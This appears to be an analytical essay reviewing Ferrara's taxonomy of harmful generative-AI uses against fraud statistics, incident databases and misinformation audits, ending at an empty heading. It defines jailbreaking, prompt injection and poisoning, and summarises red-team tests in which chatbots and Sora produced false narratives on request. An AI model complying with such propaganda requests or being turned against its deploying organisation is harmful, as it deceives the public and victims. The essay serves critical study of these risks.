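# Emilio Ferrara's "GenAI Against Humanity": A Taxonomy of Harmful Uses of Generative AI

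## How the paper classifies harmful uses

Emilio Ferrara's *GenAI against humanity* (2024) is a survey article about the harm people can do with generative AI (GenAI), which produces new text, images, audio or video. Most earlier AI recognised patterns or made predictions. Ferrara, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, classifies malicious uses by the type of harm and the intent of whoever causes it. Together, these two categories form a grid of twelve cells. The article also includes scenarios, news cases and six countermeasures.

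Large language models (LLMs), which generate text, get most of the attention. Developers train an LLM on a large body of writing until it predicts well which words come next, and the trained model then generates its reply piece by piece. Ferrara describes models as "accessing" their training data when they answer, which is misleading. Training produces a set of numerical parameters, and the model has no archive to search unless someone connects it to one. It can therefore produce a fluent but fabricated letter as easily as an accurate summary.

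The article's premise is that generative AI became more accessible in the early 2020s as computing power became cheaper, open-source tools spread, and cloud services with simple interfaces let people without technical training use it. Ferrara presents this mostly as a gain for individuals and small organisations, but the lower costs also help swindlers. In *The Generative AI Paradox*, Ferrara (2026) later called this effect "cost collapse" and argued that it lets more people mount attacks, act sooner after thinking of them, and keep trying until the fake looks right. The 2024 article gives no figures for how far costs fell or how many new abusers appeared.

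Ferrara posted the first version of "GenAI Against Humanity" as a preprint on 1 October 2023, and the *Journal of Computational Social Science* accepted it on 21 January 2024 as a "survey article". In a December 2023 summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, Ferrara called it a "viewpoint", which describes it better. The paper's data statement reads "No data was used in this work." For real events, Ferrara relies on 14 news articles. Some report things that happened, such as the 2019 fraud in which a cloned voice cost a British energy firm $243,000. Others are forecasts, such as a *Forbes* piece on the "disturbing future" of AI-generated realities.

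*GenAI against humanity* does not list the databases searched, the keywords or the rules for excluding studies, so readers cannot check whether its scenarios fairly represent the research on misuse. Ferrara was more systematic in a companion paper on elections, *Charting the landscape of nefarious uses of generative artificial intelligence* (2024), which includes all three. The scenarios in *GenAI against humanity* are best read as possibilities that one well-informed researcher thought worth worrying about in 2023.

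### Four harms and three intents

Ferrara groups harms into four categories by what they damage. *Harm to the person* covers threats to personal identity through identity theft, privacy breaches and defamation. *Financial and economic damage* covers fraud, financial loss and market manipulation. *Information manipulation* is the use of fake news and other deceptive content to distort what the public reads and sees. *Societal, socio-technical and infrastructural damage* ("infrastructural damage" for short) covers larger-scale harm to communities, democratic processes, technological systems and critical infrastructure.

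The intents are deception, propaganda and dishonesty. Deception means misleading people or organisations, as in scams and impersonation. Propaganda means promoting a political, ideological or commercial agenda, often by distorting facts or playing on emotions. Dishonesty means concealing or misrepresenting the truth for personal gain, competitive advantage or another ulterior motive.

Ferrara describes the classification as a 3 × 4 matrix, in which each cell pairs one harm with one intent. In the article's text, Ferrara places two examples in the matrix. Impersonation for identity theft combines harm to the person with deception, and fake news campaigns to sway public opinion combine information manipulation with propaganda.

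Ferrara classifies one scenario only by harm, but it also shows how the grid of harms and intents works. A fraudster asks an LLM to write a phone script in which the caller claims to be from the IRS, the American tax agency, and says the victim owes taxes. The harm is financial because the victim could lose money, and the intent is deception because the fraudster needs the victim to believe something false about who is calling. If a political group had volunteers make the same call to persuade voters that the government is hounding people like them, the script would barely change, but the intent would be propaganda and the harm would be information manipulation. A developer who sees only the request for a script can't tell which of these callers is asking. This is a decent argument for classifying uses by more than the output.

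Ferrara wants the matrix to help people anticipate threats and choose specific defences. The intents are the weak side of the matrix for that purpose, because they are different sorts of thing and they overlap. Propaganda is an aim, deception is mostly a method, and dishonesty is a method tied to a motive. Anyone who spreads propaganda through invented accounts is also deceiving people, and usually hiding the truth for advantage as well. Ferrara concedes that the list "does not fully encompass" the goals behind every kind of misuse and offers it as a guide, but this caveat covers only missing intents and not the overlap between the existing ones.

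Ferrara's four definitions of harm also omit bodily injury. He defines harm to the person as harm to identity, privacy and reputation.

### Nineteen scenarios with one coordinate each

Two tables in the article list what Ferrara calls proof-of-concept examples. One sorts nine scenarios by intent (two under dishonesty, three under propaganda, four under deception). The other sorts ten by harm (three under information manipulation, two under financial harm, three under personal harm, two under "techno-social" harm). Neither table classifies a scenario by both intent and harm, which is odd because the article's main device is a grid that combines them. The right-hand column of the table below adds the missing category, inferred from Ferrara's definitions. Ferrara may not agree with these inferences.

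| Scenario | Ferrara's label | Missing coordinate |
|---|---|---|
| Essays written for students | Dishonesty | No good fit; infrastructural damage at a stretch |
| Fake research papers | Dishonesty | Information manipulation |
| Imitating celebrities or public figures | Propaganda | Harm to the person, or information manipulation |
| Propaganda articles at scale | Propaganda | Information manipulation |
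| Fake historical documents | Propaganda | Information manipulation |
| Fake product reviews | Deception | Financial damage, or information manipulation |
| Invented personal testimonies | Deception | Financial damage or information manipulation, depending on use |
| Scam emails | Deception | Financial damage |
| Contracts with hidden clauses | Deception | Financial damage |
| Automated social media accounts | Information manipulation | Propaganda |
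| False medical advice | Information manipulation | None if the model errs; deception if someone spreads it knowingly |
| Deceptive advertisements | Information manipulation | Any of the three intents |
| False financial reports | Financial damage | Deception or dishonesty |
| Scripts for scam calls | Financial damage | Deception |
| Fake personal profiles | Harm to the person | Deception |
| Automated harassment | Harm to the person | None of the three |
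| Fake evidence and alibis | Harm to the person | Deception or dishonesty |
| Fake technical support | Infrastructural damage | Deception |
| Biased or prejudiced content | Infrastructural damage | None; no malicious actor needed |

Nine of the nineteen go into a cell without much argument. The trouble with the rest is instructive.

Ferrara classifies fake product reviews as deception because they mislead consumers. But a company that posts them wants to beat its rivals, and Ferrara's definition of dishonesty includes "competitive advantage". The company is also promoting a commercial agenda, which fits Ferrara's wording for propaganda. Because the reviews fit all three columns, a defender learns nothing from the choice of column.

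Classifying celebrity impersonation as propaganda raises a different problem. Ferrara describes the result as "misinformation or defamation", and defamation is harm to the person. A fabricated tweet in which a film star backs a climate policy promotes an agenda, but a fabricated racist remark by the same star may only wreck the star's reputation. Ferrara has classified a technique that people can use with quite different intents.

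The taxonomy has no intent column for harassment. Someone who runs a dozen accounts to post abuse about an ex-partner wants to hurt that person, and may do so without lying.

A model can produce biased output without anyone intending harm. It can repeat stereotypes from its training when a well-meaning user asks about another culture, which Ferrara attributes to poor fine-tuning (the later stage of training that adjusts how a model behaves). The medical scenario doesn't require malice either, since its sample prompt is a plain request for natural remedies for a heart condition, which a worried patient might type in good faith. Both are product defects and fit poorly in a scheme of malicious acts. The grid also has no category for bodily injury, so it classifies the medical case as damage to information even though the person who follows the advice may end up in hospital.

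The table sorted by intent lists hypothetical prompts, including ones about a phone called NexaPhone, a supplement called VitaBoost and a drug called Zyphorin, although its caption describes malicious deployments "in the Real World". The entries include no model names or outputs. One prompt is for a letter from Napoleon to Josephine about his strategy for Waterloo, although she died in 1814, a year before the battle. Such prompts make it easy to believe that an LLM could write these things, but they are not evidence that anyone has used one to do so or that a victim was deceived.

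### A taxonomy built from reported cases

Marchal, Xu and colleagues (2024), from Google DeepMind and two other Google units, based *Generative AI Misuse* on reported cases. They place Ferrara's article among studies that rely on "foresight analysis and hypothetical scenarios". They took an initial list of tactics from the literature, then gathered media reports from January 2023 to March 2024, using their own keyword search and a tool that scans social media, blogs and news sites. Removing duplicates and irrelevant items left 191 cases. Two of the researchers read each report, and the team revised the list as they found new patterns. Their definition of misuse requires deliberate action, so it would exclude Ferrara's biased-content scenario.

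In this scheme, a tactic is what someone does with the system. Marchal and colleagues classify fakes of human beings by whether the person is real or invented, whether the depiction is static or acts in real time, and how someone uses it. Robocalls in President Biden's voice that apparently aimed to keep New Hampshire voters at home count as impersonation, because a real person seems to be acting. Photographs of detained Indian wrestlers, altered to show them smiling, count as "appropriated likeness". The many invented accounts that defended the United Arab Emirates' presidency of a climate summit count as "sockpuppeting". All three could fall in the same cell of Ferrara's matrix, the one for information manipulation and propaganda. An investigator can often identify the tactic from the content and the account that posted it. Intent is harder to establish, and Marchal and colleagues call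 their reading of actors' goals "an educated guess".

They also distinguish exploiting what a system can do from attacking the system itself, which Ferrara's matrix does not. Cloning a voice for a scam is exploitation because the tool works as its makers designed it. Attacks include jailbreaking (stripping away a model's safety restrictions), prompt injection (slipping it manipulative instructions) and poisoning (corrupting its training data). The distinction matters for defence because a developer can patch a model against some attacks, but a voice product is meant to produce realistic speech. In Ferrara's matrix, a saboteur who poisons a hospital's AI model and a criminal who uses an intact model to write phishing emails to the hospital could both fall under infrastructural damage.

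Nearly nine in ten of the 191 cases involved exploitation. Almost all the attacks came from researchers testing for weaknesses. The only two exceptions Marchal and colleagues found were a tool that lets artists spoil their images for use in AI training and a chatbot offered without content restrictions, though they add that others probably go unreported. They also found that most misuse took minimal technical skill. This fits Ferrara's premise about access but can't confirm it, because every case dates from after cheap tools had spread and there is no earlier period to compare.

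Opinion manipulation is the most common goal at 26.5%, followed by profit at 20.5% and fraud at 18.1%. According to the table, these are shares of 249 pairings of a tactic with a goal, although the text describes them as shares of reported cases. A single scam that combined a cloned voice with forged documents therefore counts twice. Research demonstrations account for 37 of the 249 pairings. Excluding them raises opinion manipulation to about 31%, profit to 24% and fraud to 21%.

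Opinion manipulation matches Ferrara's propaganda reasonably well, and fraud matches deception. Profit is a poorer match. Some of it is dishonest, such as mass-producing low-quality AI-written books to sell on Amazon. But 11 of the 51 profit pairings involve non-consensual intimate imagery, including paid services that "undress" women in photographs, and sellers of these services don't need to deceive their customers. Harassment makes up another 6.4%, and Ferrara has no column for it.

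All these numbers depend on what journalists found worth covering. Marchal and colleagues acknowledge that the press favours sensational incidents and that companies keep quiet about covert attacks, such as the use of GenAI to disguise malicious code. When they presented the work at a machine learning conference, they used "Media Data" in the subtitle, which is more accurate than the "Real-World Data" in the longer version's subtitle. The figures are also dated, since they cover the fifteen months ending in March 2024.

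### What later incident counts add

Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, coded 499 generative AI incidents from two public databases whose editors review each entry by hand. For each incident, they recorded up to two harms, who suffered them, and every cause that applied. Allowing two harms would settle many of the disputes in the table above, because a defamatory political fake can count as harm to both a person and public information.

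Li and colleagues found that malicious use was the most common cause, present in 198 of 499 incidents, or about 40%. Ferrara was therefore right to focus on it, but a scheme built around malicious actors leaves out the other 301 incidents. These include cases in which a model invented facts or developers collected people's data without consent. Li and colleagues' classification also covers Ferrara's biased-content scenario, under poor-quality training data. They found that most incidents harmed people who had never used the system involved. Ferrara's matrix doesn't include whether the victim used the tool, which is a real omission because warnings inside a chatbot don't reach people who never use it.

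In addition, all nineteen scenarios in Ferrara's tables concern LLMs, although recorded abuse was less typical of text than of other media. Li and colleagues found that malicious use was the leading cause for systems that produce images, audio or video, while text systems typically failed by inventing facts. Of the 56 instances of impersonation counted by Marchal and colleagues, 28 used audio, 21 used video and only 3 used text. Ferrara does discuss cloned voices and deepfakes (synthetic or altered media that show people saying or doing what they did not) elsewhere in the article. The recorded cases may also overstate the difference between media, because Li and colleagues suspect that the public over-reports deepfakes, which are easy to understand and make good stories.

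If Raza (2026) is right in *The Deepfakes We Missed*, publicity greatly distorts the ranking of goals. One fake video of a head of state brings international coverage, while sexual fakes of schoolchildren and cloned-voice calls to grandparents mostly appear as totals in annual reports. Drawing on complaints, victim surveys and incident records from 2022 to 2026, Raza ranks intimate imagery made by the victims' peers first by number of victims. This is a position paper, and Raza grants that no single source is comprehensive or free of reporting bias. Still, if Raza's ranking is even roughly correct, the most widespread abuse is a harm to the person, and its motives (bullying, sexual gratification, money) fit badly under deception, propaganda or dishonesty.

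Complaint records indicate how few cases the press covers. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) cites an FBI report for 2025 with about 4,400 investment-fraud complaints that mentioned AI, and losses of $632 million. Those complaints cover one type of fraud in one country in one year, while the media sample has 191 cases of all types. A mention of AI in a complaint does not prove that the fraudster used it, so the FBI figure is also uncertain.

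Nobody has the deployment figures needed to turn such counts into rates. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) covers 296 deepfake incidents, drawn from 1,114 media reports between March 2017 and September 2025, and notes that no regulator counts incidents per unit of deployment. A rise in reported fakes could therefore mean that each user has become more dangerous, that there are more users, or that reporters are paying closer attention.

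## Scenarios of harm to people and their money

In addition to the text prompts in its tables, the 2024 article describes how criminals could use generated faces, forged evidence, personalised emails, automated abuse, cloned voices and fake accounts. Nearly all of these schemes exploit something people accept as proof of who or what they are dealing with, such as a familiar voice or a realistic receipt. Generative AI should matter most where that proof used to be hard to fake and nobody checks anything else.

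### Invented people

When Ferrara wrote, one website already sold a "unique, worry-free" fake person for $2.99, or a thousand for $1,000, and another gave portraits away. Such pictures have innocent uses in video games and on company websites. They appeal to swindlers because a victim can't expose the fraud by finding the originals online, as can happen with photographs stolen from a real person. Ferrara cites a *New York Times* article for the claim that spies, right-wing propagandists and online harassers had already used fake faces.

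A face alone is of little use to an attacker because most people also look for evidence of a person's life, but an LLM can write a biography to go with it. In the 2026 paper, Ferrara worries about "credible witnesses", invented people whose accounts look consistent over time and across platforms. The paper also describes a January 2024 demonstration in which Reddit users generated a persona and matching proof of identity. The demonstration shows that the forgery was possible, but not that it got past a bank's checks.

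Employers have met a version of this scheme in online job interviews. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Report* (2026), which summarises complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center, describes applicants whose voices appear to be fake because their lips don't quite follow the words or a cough doesn't match the picture. The FBI thinks these applicants mostly want access to the employer's private network. They rely on the employer assuming that the person answering questions on camera is the person on the CV.

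### Alibis, evidence and receipts

Fabricated evidence could help a guilty person escape blame or make an innocent one look guilty. Ferrara's example is an LLM that writes a detailed alibi, with fictional events and meetings, for someone who claims to have attended a conference in Boston from 1 to 5 June 2023. The model can write a consistent story, but it can't add the suspect's name to the organisers' attendance list or the hotel's records, which a detective would ask to see. Generated photographs or video would be more dangerous, because a court might treat them as independent support for the story.

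Ferrara's evidence on this point is thin. The article says AI could help people "conceive the 'perfect crime'" and cites a *Vice* piece whose title is about fake records of historical events. For alibis, it reports researchers' concerns and quotes a general article on cybersecurity, but gives no case in which a defendant used a generated alibi. (Ferrara also notes the reverse problem, that people can dismiss true evidence as fake.)

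Expense fraud is a smaller-scale use of the same ability, and there is better evidence for it. In the 2026 paper, Ferrara cites 2025 reporting of a measurable increase in AI-generated receipts. A fake can have the right logo and typeface, a plausible list of items and signs of wear. An employee who submits one for a dinner that never happened gains a modest sum, and the person approving it probably has many other claims to review. Companies have responded by using software to check the files and by comparing claims with other information, such as whether the employee was in the city shown on the receipt.

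The 2024 article anticipated this fairly well when it warned that cheap generated documents might match the quality of "costly custom-made fakes". Ferrara's later paper doesn't give a rate for fake receipts or a total for the losses, so the size of the problem remains unclear.

### Personalised phishing

Spear phishing uses information about one target, such as an employer's name or a recent trip, to make a message convincing, whereas ordinary phishing sends the same message to many people. Ferrara argues that spear phishing used to be worth the effort mainly against governments and businesses, and that AI tools that gather personal data will make it more common and more effective. Personal details then stop being a reliable sign that a message is genuine. If a scammer's email mentions your daughter's school and the right date for the school trip, you may assume that the school sent it.

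The article offers no experiment or click rates to support this prediction about cost. The FBI's complaint figures are compatible with it. Complaints of phishing and spoofing fell from 298,878 in 2023 to 191,561 in 2025, while reported losses rose from $18.7 million to $215.8 million, so the average loss per complaint rose from about $63 to about $1,127. Better-targeted messages could produce that pattern, but so could a few very large thefts or a change in who files complaints. Only 803 of the 2025 complaints mentioned AI, but that doesn't settle the question either, because the recipient of a well-written email can't know whether a person or an AI wrote it.

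### Harassment and sexual deepfakes

Automating harassment mostly saves the attacker work. A man with a grudge might write twenty abusive messages in an evening, while software can write thousands. Ferrara also mentions automated phone calls and fake social media accounts that spread lies about a business or a private person. These accounts exploit readers' tendency to assume that twenty complaints from twenty accounts come from twenty unhappy people.

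The FBI received 21,557 complaints of harassment or stalking in 2025, up from 11,672 in 2024. Of the 2025 complaints, 763 mentioned AI. The FBI has no comparable AI count for 2024, so these numbers don't show whether AI contributed to the rise.

The 2024 article gives non-consensual sexual deepfakes much less space than their later importance deserves. Ferrara mentions them in half a sentence, in a paragraph about alibis, and they appear in none of the nineteen scenarios he tabulates. Sexual deepfakes made by victims' peers are first in Raza's ranking.

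Unlike a scam, these images can also do harm without deceiving anyone. Pupils who pass round a fake nude of a classmate may know that it is fake, but she is humiliated anyway, and proving the picture false doesn't undo the harm.

Ferrara gives sexual deepfakes more attention in the 2026 paper. In early 2024, deepfakes of Taylor Swift spread so quickly that the social network X temporarily blocked searches for her name. Many people had already seen them by then, and copies can keep returning after a platform removes the first upload. A schoolgirl targeted in the same way can't expect a large company to block searches for her name.

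Financial statistics hardly reflect this kind of harm. The FBI counted 355 AI-related complaints from people aged 17 or younger in 2025, with total losses of $126,391. It doesn't report how many involved sexual images. Even if most did, they would rank near the bottom by money lost.

### Cloned voices and faces

Ferrara opens the 2024 article with the 2019 voice fraud and says without qualification that the voice was AI-generated. The original report, The Wall Street Journal's *Fraudsters Used AI to Mimic CEO’s Voice in Unusual Cybercrime Case* (2019), is worded less definitely. It describes how the head of a British energy firm took a call from a man he believed was his boss at the German parent company. The caller wanted €220,000 ($243,000) sent to a Hungarian supplier within the hour. The executive recognised the slight German accent and the melody of the voice, and he paid.

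The case is good evidence that a familiar voice can get a large payment approved, but the evidence that AI made the voice is weak. The claim that software produced it comes mainly from Rüdiger Kirsch, a fraud expert at the firm's insurer, Euler Hermes, who believed that the criminals had used a commercial product. He recorded his own voice with one and thought the copy sounded real. His test shows that software could have done the job in 2019, but a talented mimic might have done it too. The Wall Street Journal reports no forensic analysis of a recording. Investigators had identified no suspects, the police inquiry had ended, and the insurer would not name the companies, which made the claim hard for outsiders to check.

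The case also shows that other cues can expose a fraud when the voice is convincing. The fraudsters rang again to say that the parent company had reimbursed the money, and then a third time to ask for another payment. The executive had no doubts about the voice, but he refused because the reimbursement had not arrived and the third call came from an Austrian number.

The Wall Street Journal also quoted Irakli Beridze, who ran a United Nations centre on AI and robotics. He imagined a similar fraud by video, with the boss's familiar expressions as well as his voice, and said "you wouldn't have any doubts at all". Something close to this happened in Hong Kong in early 2024. Ferrara, citing press reports, writes that a phishing message led an employee to a confidential video meeting with people who looked and sounded like senior colleagues. The fraudsters had faked the meeting using publicly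 available video and voice recordings. They followed up with ordinary-looking instructions and approvals, and the employee sent about $25 million to several accounts.

This case is stronger evidence than the one from 2019 because the police described the method. It also shows that a deepfake can play a limited part in a fraud. The fake meeting only had to remove the employee's doubt about whether the request was genuine, and the money was then sent through the company's normal payment process.

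Ransom calls to families rely on panic as well as recognition. Ferrara describes calls in which a child seems to beg a parent for a wire transfer, in a voice that criminals cloned from a few seconds of audio on social media. A panicked parent is unlikely to hang up and call the child's own number. In December 2025 the FBI warned of a related trick, in which criminals use altered "proof-of-life" media to demand a ransom for someone they haven't kidnapped. Victims reported only a little over $5 million in losses to "distress" scams in 2025, a small sum given the attention these scams receive, though some families no doubt feel too foolish to report them.

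Some banks identify customers by voice, using software that compares the caller with a stored sample. An attacker who targets this software doesn't need to frighten anyone. Ferrara says AI "can potentially" defeat such systems and notes that some financial companies release information based on a voice match. The article names no company whose system has been defeated this way and gives no success rate.

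### Fake accounts that did not need generative AI

Ferrara illustrates the fake-customer scenario with cases from three large companies. JPMorgan Chase bought a student-aid platform that supposedly had 4.25 million customer accounts and later found that only 300,000 were legitimate. The seller had allegedly hired a data scientist to fabricate most of the rest. Wells Fargo employees opened at least 3.5 million accounts using existing customers' data without their consent. PayPal disclosed that it believed 4.5 million of its accounts were illegitimate.

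Ferrara presents the Wells Fargo, JPMorgan and PayPal cases as examples of how generative AI can "scale up" fake accounts, but doesn't show that anyone used it in any of them. The Wells Fargo accounts belonged to real customers, not synthetic people, and the employees' main advantage was that they already had the customers' data. In the JPMorgan case, the fabricated records seem to have been meant to inflate a number that a buyer would read, and a list of names and addresses can do that without faces or voices. PayPal's figure is the company's estimate of how many accounts were suspect, and it doesn't indicate how people made them.

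The examples do support the more modest claim that people have strong incentives to invent customers and that large financial companies can fail to notice millions of bad accounts. But if older methods allowed fraud on this scale, a shortage of convincing content wasn't what limited it. Generative AI would make more difference where each account has to pass an individual check, such as a photograph, an identity document or a conversation with staff. To show that, we would need to compare how often fake applicants got through before and after the new tools, and none of these cases provides that comparison.

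### What official fraud figures measure

The FBI's report for 2025 was its first to give losses from AI-related scams, according to KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026). The FBI counted 22,364 complaints about these scams and $893 million in losses. AARP, an organisation for older Americans, puts losses from all internet crime reported to the FBI that year at $20.9 billion, so AI-related scams accounted for about 4% of the total.

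The table below uses the FBI's counts for the crimes closest to Ferrara's scenarios. The percentages compare complaints that mentioned AI with all complaints of the same type.

| Crime type | Complaints mentioning AI | Share of that type | Losses in those complaints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | 4,356 | 6.0% | $632.0 million |
| Extortion | 1,764 | 2.0% | $2.9 million |
| Phishing and spoofing | 803 | 0.4% | $10.3 million |
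| Harassment and stalking | 763 | 3.5% | $1.4 million |
| Employment fraud | 691 | 2.8% | $12.6 million |
| Romance and "distress" scams | 626 | 2.7% | $19.0 million |
| Identity theft | 460 | 1.5% | $1.6 million |
| Business email compromise | 135 | 0.5% | $30.3 million |

Investment fraud accounts for about 71% of the AI-related losses. Scammers use chatbots to hold thousands of slightly different conversations, and they make fake videos of celebrities and executives endorsing the investment. Ferrara's financial scenarios include false company reports and scam calls, but not the slow process of winning an investor's trust, which seems to be where most of the reported money is lost. Business email compromise, in which criminals pose as an executive or supplier to redirect a payment, accounts for only 135 of the AI-related complaints, but the losses average about $224,000 per complaint.

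Victims can fail to notice AI as well as wrongly blame it. A woman who loses her savings to a chatbot may always believe she was talking to a man. The FBI notes that total investment losses exceeded $8 billion and concludes that many victims don't realise how far AI was involved. Most of the other scams may have used no AI, so the gap between $632 million and $8 billion doesn't prove the FBI's conclusion, though it may well be true.

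### The Binance theft

In October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, about seven times all the AI-related losses in the FBI's 2025 report. Whether the theft belongs in the same category as those losses is disputed. Radcliffe's *FBI Says North Korea Behind $6 Billion Binance Crypto Theft* reports that the FBI held North Korea responsible. North Korea denies responsibility.

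Binance's incident report, as summarised by Constantin (2026) in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*, describes five months of preparation. In June an engineer on the wallet team downloaded a compromised developer tool. Binance found the infection and replaced his computer, but the attackers had already learned what he did and whom he worked with. In September they approached another engineer, who was looking for a new job. He went through several rounds of interviews with a company that didn't exist, including a video call with its supposed chief executive, and then downloaded a coding test that contained malware. On 20 October the attackers used his computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to gain control of two wallet developers' systems. Nine days later they used stolen credentials to start emptying the wallets.

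Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, thinks the attackers' own use of AI mattered little. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, he lists the poisoned software, the fake recruiter, the malicious file, the reused credentials and the overly broad permissions, and says "None of it required a model." He thinks the new element was that the victim had an AI tool the attackers could use. Cybore makes a product that looks for suspicious activity in Zoom calls, so Segal has an interest in drawing attention to fake interviews, but his list matches the sequence in Binance's report.

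Binance's founder, Changpeng Zhao, told Yahoo Finance after the theft that AI is "making hacking so much easier now". 24/7 Wall St.'s *Binance's $6.3 Billion Hack* (2026) presents this as Zhao blaming AI for the breach, although his remark is about hacking in general. Roberts (2026), in *Binance will survive the $6.3 billion hack*, expects AI to "turbocharge" such thefts soon, but that forecast is not a claim about this theft. The public evidence better supports Segal's view, though that could change if investigators found, for example, that the chief executive on the video call was a deepfake.

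In Ferrara's grid, the theft would count as financial damage through deception. That category fits the fake interview well enough, but it doesn't cover what happened on 20 October. In Ferrara's scenarios, an attacker brings a generative model and uses its output to fool someone. At Binance, the model belonged to the victim, and the attackers probably valued it for what it could reach inside the company. Marchal and colleagues' distinction between exploiting an AI system's abilities and attacking the system is more useful here, though it is unclear from Constantin's account which occurred. The attackers may have tricked the tool, or they may have given it ordinary commands from a stolen account. In the second case, tighter limits on the tool's access might have stopped them at that step, but better detection of fake faces and voices would not have.

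## Scenarios of harm to public information and infrastructure

Harm to public information is harder to measure than a company's losses from fraud, because a false story can reach millions of people without changing anyone's mind. Evidence that AI models can write convincing falsehoods doesn't show that people see them or that they affect beliefs or votes. Ferrara's 2024 article presents test results only for what models can write.

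In the article's main information scenario, someone gives an LLM a false narrative and gets back many well-written versions within seconds. In another, an LLM runs hundreds of Twitter accounts that push a political agenda or spread false claims about a health issue, so that a few operators look like a popular movement. Campaigns like this used to need either a large staff or a lot of copying and pasting. Repeated text helps investigators link accounts, but an LLM can word every post differently.

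Spreading false medical advice takes less organisation. Ferrara cites a *Guardian* report that warned mushroom pickers about foraging books on Amazon that appeared to be written by AI. The sellers presumably wanted easy money and didn't care whether the books were accurate, but a reader who trusts a wrong description could be poisoned.

### The test behind the 80% figure

Ferrara writes that ChatGPT complied about 80% of the time when researchers asked it for content based on false narratives. The researchers worked for NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites and keeps a database of false claims. *The Next Great Misinformation Superspreader* (Brewster, Arvanitis and Sadeghi, 2023) reports that in January 2023 they took 100 of the 1,131 false narratives in its database and gave ChatGPT leading prompts about each one. Many prompts asked for an article in the voice of a known conspiracy theorist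 or a state news agency. ChatGPT produced 80 of the 100 narratives and refused others, including a request to argue, as Donald Trump, that Barack Obama was born in Kenya.

The 80% is a share of narratives. Some took as many as five tries, so the share of individual prompts that worked was presumably lower. Brewster and colleagues were testing what a propagandist could get out of the tool, and they state that they weren't measuring what ordinary users would see.

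Ferrara's 80% figure is for GPT-3.5 and comes from NewsGuard's follow-up report, *Despite OpenAI's Promises, the Company's New AI Tool Produces Misinformation More Frequently* (Arvanitis, Sadeghi and Brewster, 2023). Given the same prompts in March 2023, the newer GPT-4 produced all 100 narratives and added fewer disclaimers (23, against 51 for GPT-3.5). Ferrara quotes the milder result, although the report's main finding was that the newer model did worse.

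Arvanitis and colleagues counted an answer as misinformation even if the model went on to debunk it. This strict rule makes sense here because a propagandist can delete the debunking. A bigger limitation is that some prompts told the model to leave out contrary evidence. A model that then writes a one-sided article is following instructions, as it would for a novelist writing a character with fringe views. The tests show that OpenAI's safeguards in early 2023 barely slowed down a determined user, but they didn't measure how much a propagandist gained over writing the article by hand.

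In the closest recent equivalent, *Risky AI*, Blachez, Chomnalez and Marchl (2026) asked three voice assistants for scripts that presented 20 false claims as true. ChatGPT Voice and Gemini Live complied for about half of the claims, although ChatGPT Voice declined all five about health. Amazon's Alexa+ refused every time. Video was less well protected. In *OpenAI’s Sora*, Rubinson and Chomnalez (2025) got Sora 2 to make realistic videos of 16 out of 20 false claims. The Alexa+ result shows that a company can build a product that refuses such requests, but someone planning a disinformation campaign will use a different tool.

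### What people come across

NewsGuard regularly tests whether chatbots repeat false claims about current news. Its *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reports that the leading chatbots did so 35% of the time in August 2025, up from 18% a year earlier. Over the same year, the share of questions they declined to answer fell from 31% to zero because they had started to search the web. NewsGuard sorts answers into false claims, refusals and correct debunks, so the share of correct debunks must also have risen, from 51% to 65%.

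The rates also vary between audits. NewsGuard's *AI False Claim Monitor* (2025) reported a false-claim rate of 20% in July 2025, a month before the 35% result. The January 2026 edition of NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) reported a rate of more than 28%, based on ten false claims put to each of 11 chatbots. With so few claims, one unusually deceptive claim can change the average considerably. NewsGuard repeated the audit in May 2026 with another ten claims, but it releases those results only to people who fill in a form.

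The most useful recent test compares chatbots with web search, which people would otherwise use. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes an experiment with NewsGuard on 15 false narratives spread by Russia, China and Iran. For each narrative, the researchers wrote one neutral question and one that assumed the story was true, such as why Ukraine had bombed a monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. Six chatbots with web access debunked the narratives about three-quarters of the time. They failed to challenge a falsehood less often than traditional search results did, while the AI summaries above search results failed more often. Google objected that such questions are rare in normal use. That is a fair objection to treating the failure rates as estimates of everyday risk, but it applies less to the comparison between chatbots and search.

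So far, only about 10% of Americans use chatbots for news at least sometimes, according to Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026). About half of those users report seeing something they believed was inaccurate, but some of them will have been wrong about that, and other users will have missed errors.

Social media is the more likely route for deliberate propaganda. *Synthetic politics* (Chen, Ye and colleagues, 2025), co-written by Ferrara, examined political images shared on X around the 2024 US presidential election. Detection software classified about 12% of the shared images as AI-generated, and about 10% of users accounted for 80% of the sharing of those images. The study doesn't show how many of the images deceived anyone, and a synthetic image can be obviously fake to its audience, such as a picture of a candidate riding a lion.

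### Supply, demand and persuasion

Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier argued in *Misinformation reloaded?* (2023) that fears about generative AI and misinformation are overblown. In their account, the internet already holds far more false content than anyone could read, yet most people see little of it, and a small group that seeks it out consumes most of it. If attention and demand limit how much misinformation people consume, most additional false articles written by AI would go unread. More realistic fakes would also make little difference, since crude ones already satisfy people who want to believe them.

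NPR reports that propagandists have used generative AI to publish more articles on at least one pro-Kremlin site. But more articles don't necessarily bring more readers, which is a serious problem for Ferrara's mass-production scenario.

Ferrara's later work contains two possible replies, personalisation and interaction. Ferrara's 2026 paper describes campaigns that split the public into small segments and write a different story for each one's fears and grievances. Tailored stories could create demand where a generic story would find none. They could also be harder to correct, because people outside the segment may never see them. A chatbot can interact with people by asking what they are unsure about, adjusting its argument and continuing for weeks. Someone who wants company or help with a decision isn't looking for propaganda, so the usual limit on demand may not protect them.

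A large experiment supports some of these replies much more than others. For *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had nearly 77,000 people in Britain discuss politics with 19 language models. These conversations changed people's stated opinions more than a static written message did. Personalisation added little. Training a model for persuasion and telling it how to argue mattered more, mostly because the model then made many more factual claims. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make those claims less accurate.

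So Ferrara seems to be right about interaction and at least partly wrong about personalisation. But the objection about demand still applies in a narrower form, because the participants had agreed to talk to a chatbot about politics. A campaign would first have to get people to start the conversation and then keep them in it. The experiment also measured survey opinions, which are easier to shift than votes.

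### The New Hampshire robocalls

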